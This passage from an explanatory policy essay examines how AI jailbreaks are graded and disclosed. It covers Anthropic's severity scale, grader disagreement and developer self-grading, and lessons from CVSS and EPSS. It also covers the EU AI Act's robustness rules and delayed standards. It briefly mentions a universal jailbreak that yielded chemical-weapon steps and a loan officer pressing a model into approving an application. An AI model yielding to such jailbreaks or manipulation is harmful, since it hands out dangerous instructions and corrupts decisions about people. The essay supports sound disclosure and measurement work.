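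*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI has no "common measuring stick" and would grade models by hazard level. It asks federal agencies to define the levels within six months, like those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require specific safeguards. Developers would then know how strong their safeguards need to be, but examiners would still need a way to measure whether they are that strong.

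Graders may also disagree about the same jailbreak. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS reports testing this by having several people grade the same cases independently. In a 2023 study of ordinary software flaws by Julia Wunder and colleagues, 59 professionals rated flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. Jailbreaks are probably harder to grade consistently, because the grader has to know what every other widely available model can do.

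Disagreement matters more when the grader has an interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them, often by criteria they don't publish. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood expert testing, so they have a reason to grade leniently. The rule that a calculated level can't go down offers limited protection, because a lenient grader can give lower scores on the four axes.

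Some reports may not get a grade at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with partly redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about chemical and biological weapons, but researchers must first agree to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement and can publish it once Anthropic agrees on the timing.

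Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. They also want published criteria and appeals to an independent expert. Eventually, they want an outside organization to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. Their example is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain from more outside testing, but that doesn't weaken the argument that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own failures.

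### What happened to severity scores for software

Security teams have used a shared severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for two decades. It rates each software flaw from 0 to 10, and Log4Shell got a 10. Anthropic cites CVSS as a precedent. The score gave software companies, their customers and regulators a common way to describe severity, which Anthropic and the administration lacked in June.

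Organizations ran into trouble when they used the severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. According to Resilient Cyber, the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, or how much the machine matters to its owner. It cites research that found choosing flaws by this score alone was no better than choosing them at random. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency stopped using the score to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and replaced it with a decision procedure that includes such factors.

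FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* addresses part of the problem by separating a flaw's fixed qualities from the current threat and each user's own situation. If users don't supply the last two, the system uses worst-case values. Many users never do, and they treat the resulting general score as a measure of their own risk.

People could make the same mistake with a jailbreak level. Jailbreaking a chatbot that answers questions about parcels is much less serious than jailbreaking an agent that can change a bank's software, even if the technique is identical. Anthropic's four axes don't include what the model is connected to, so each company that deploys the model would have to add this itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

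Security teams now combine severity scores with another system, EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, using EPSS can cover the same risk as relying on severity scores, with about an eighth of the repair work. Nobody can yet make a similar forecast for jailbreaks, because it would require extensive records of which jailbreaks attackers have used, and developers hold most of those records.

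By December 2026 there were more proposals but still no shared standard. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, is drafting a score for AI flaws in general. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of that project, recommends that the project host a jailbreak scale. The Frontier Model Forum's CVSS-style scale, which Ferreira described in November, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, which suggests that the industry is converging on which criteria to use. But the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the objection about companies grading themselves applies here too.

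### What European law asks of systems that decide about people

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires many systems that decide about people to resist manipulation, although nobody has suspended a credit score because an applicant borrowed money from a relative for a day. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits or select students for admission. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't cover rules that people wrote entirely by hand. The invented lender's three-line decision tree would therefore fall outside the Act if a manager had written it, but probably not if a program had learned it from past loans.

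Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It doesn't define that level or how to measure it, and no agreed scale exists yet. The Act directs the European Commission to work with measurement organizations to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The same article requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to cover the former employee who knows which phrases get a loan approved. Ordinary gaming fits less well. An applicant who borrows $1,800 for a day reports a true balance through the proper form, and a court might not regard this as exploiting a weakness in the system. The lender may have chosen a poor rule, but that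 is closer to a problem of accuracy. A loan officer who keeps pressing a language model until it approves a friend's application isn't an unauthorized third party, since the officer is entitled to use the system.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires transparency mainly toward the deployer. The company that supplies a credit-scoring system has to give the lender instructions that help it interpret the results. The instructions must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the supplier tested the system. Applicants don't receive these instructions, but under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

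This arrangement resembles the compromise of showing a rule to auditors but hiding it from applicants. Refused applicants at least get an explanation they can contest, but it comes too late for people who want to plan before they apply. Refused applicants may also work out the rule by comparing their explanations.

### Standards that arrive after the law

European laws of this kind usually leave the technical details to standards bodies. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including ones on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October, they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

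The law's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because companies still had no standards to follow. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

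The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document attacks on them. Developers can choose from many methods of evaluating jailbreaks, but there is no agreed standard.

A standard can help without settling on one number. It can require a supplier to write down its threat model, test the system against people who know the rule, and keep records that an inspector can check. But if each supplier chooses which manipulations to test, a lender still can't compare two products, because the supplier that tries harder to break its own system will report the worse result.
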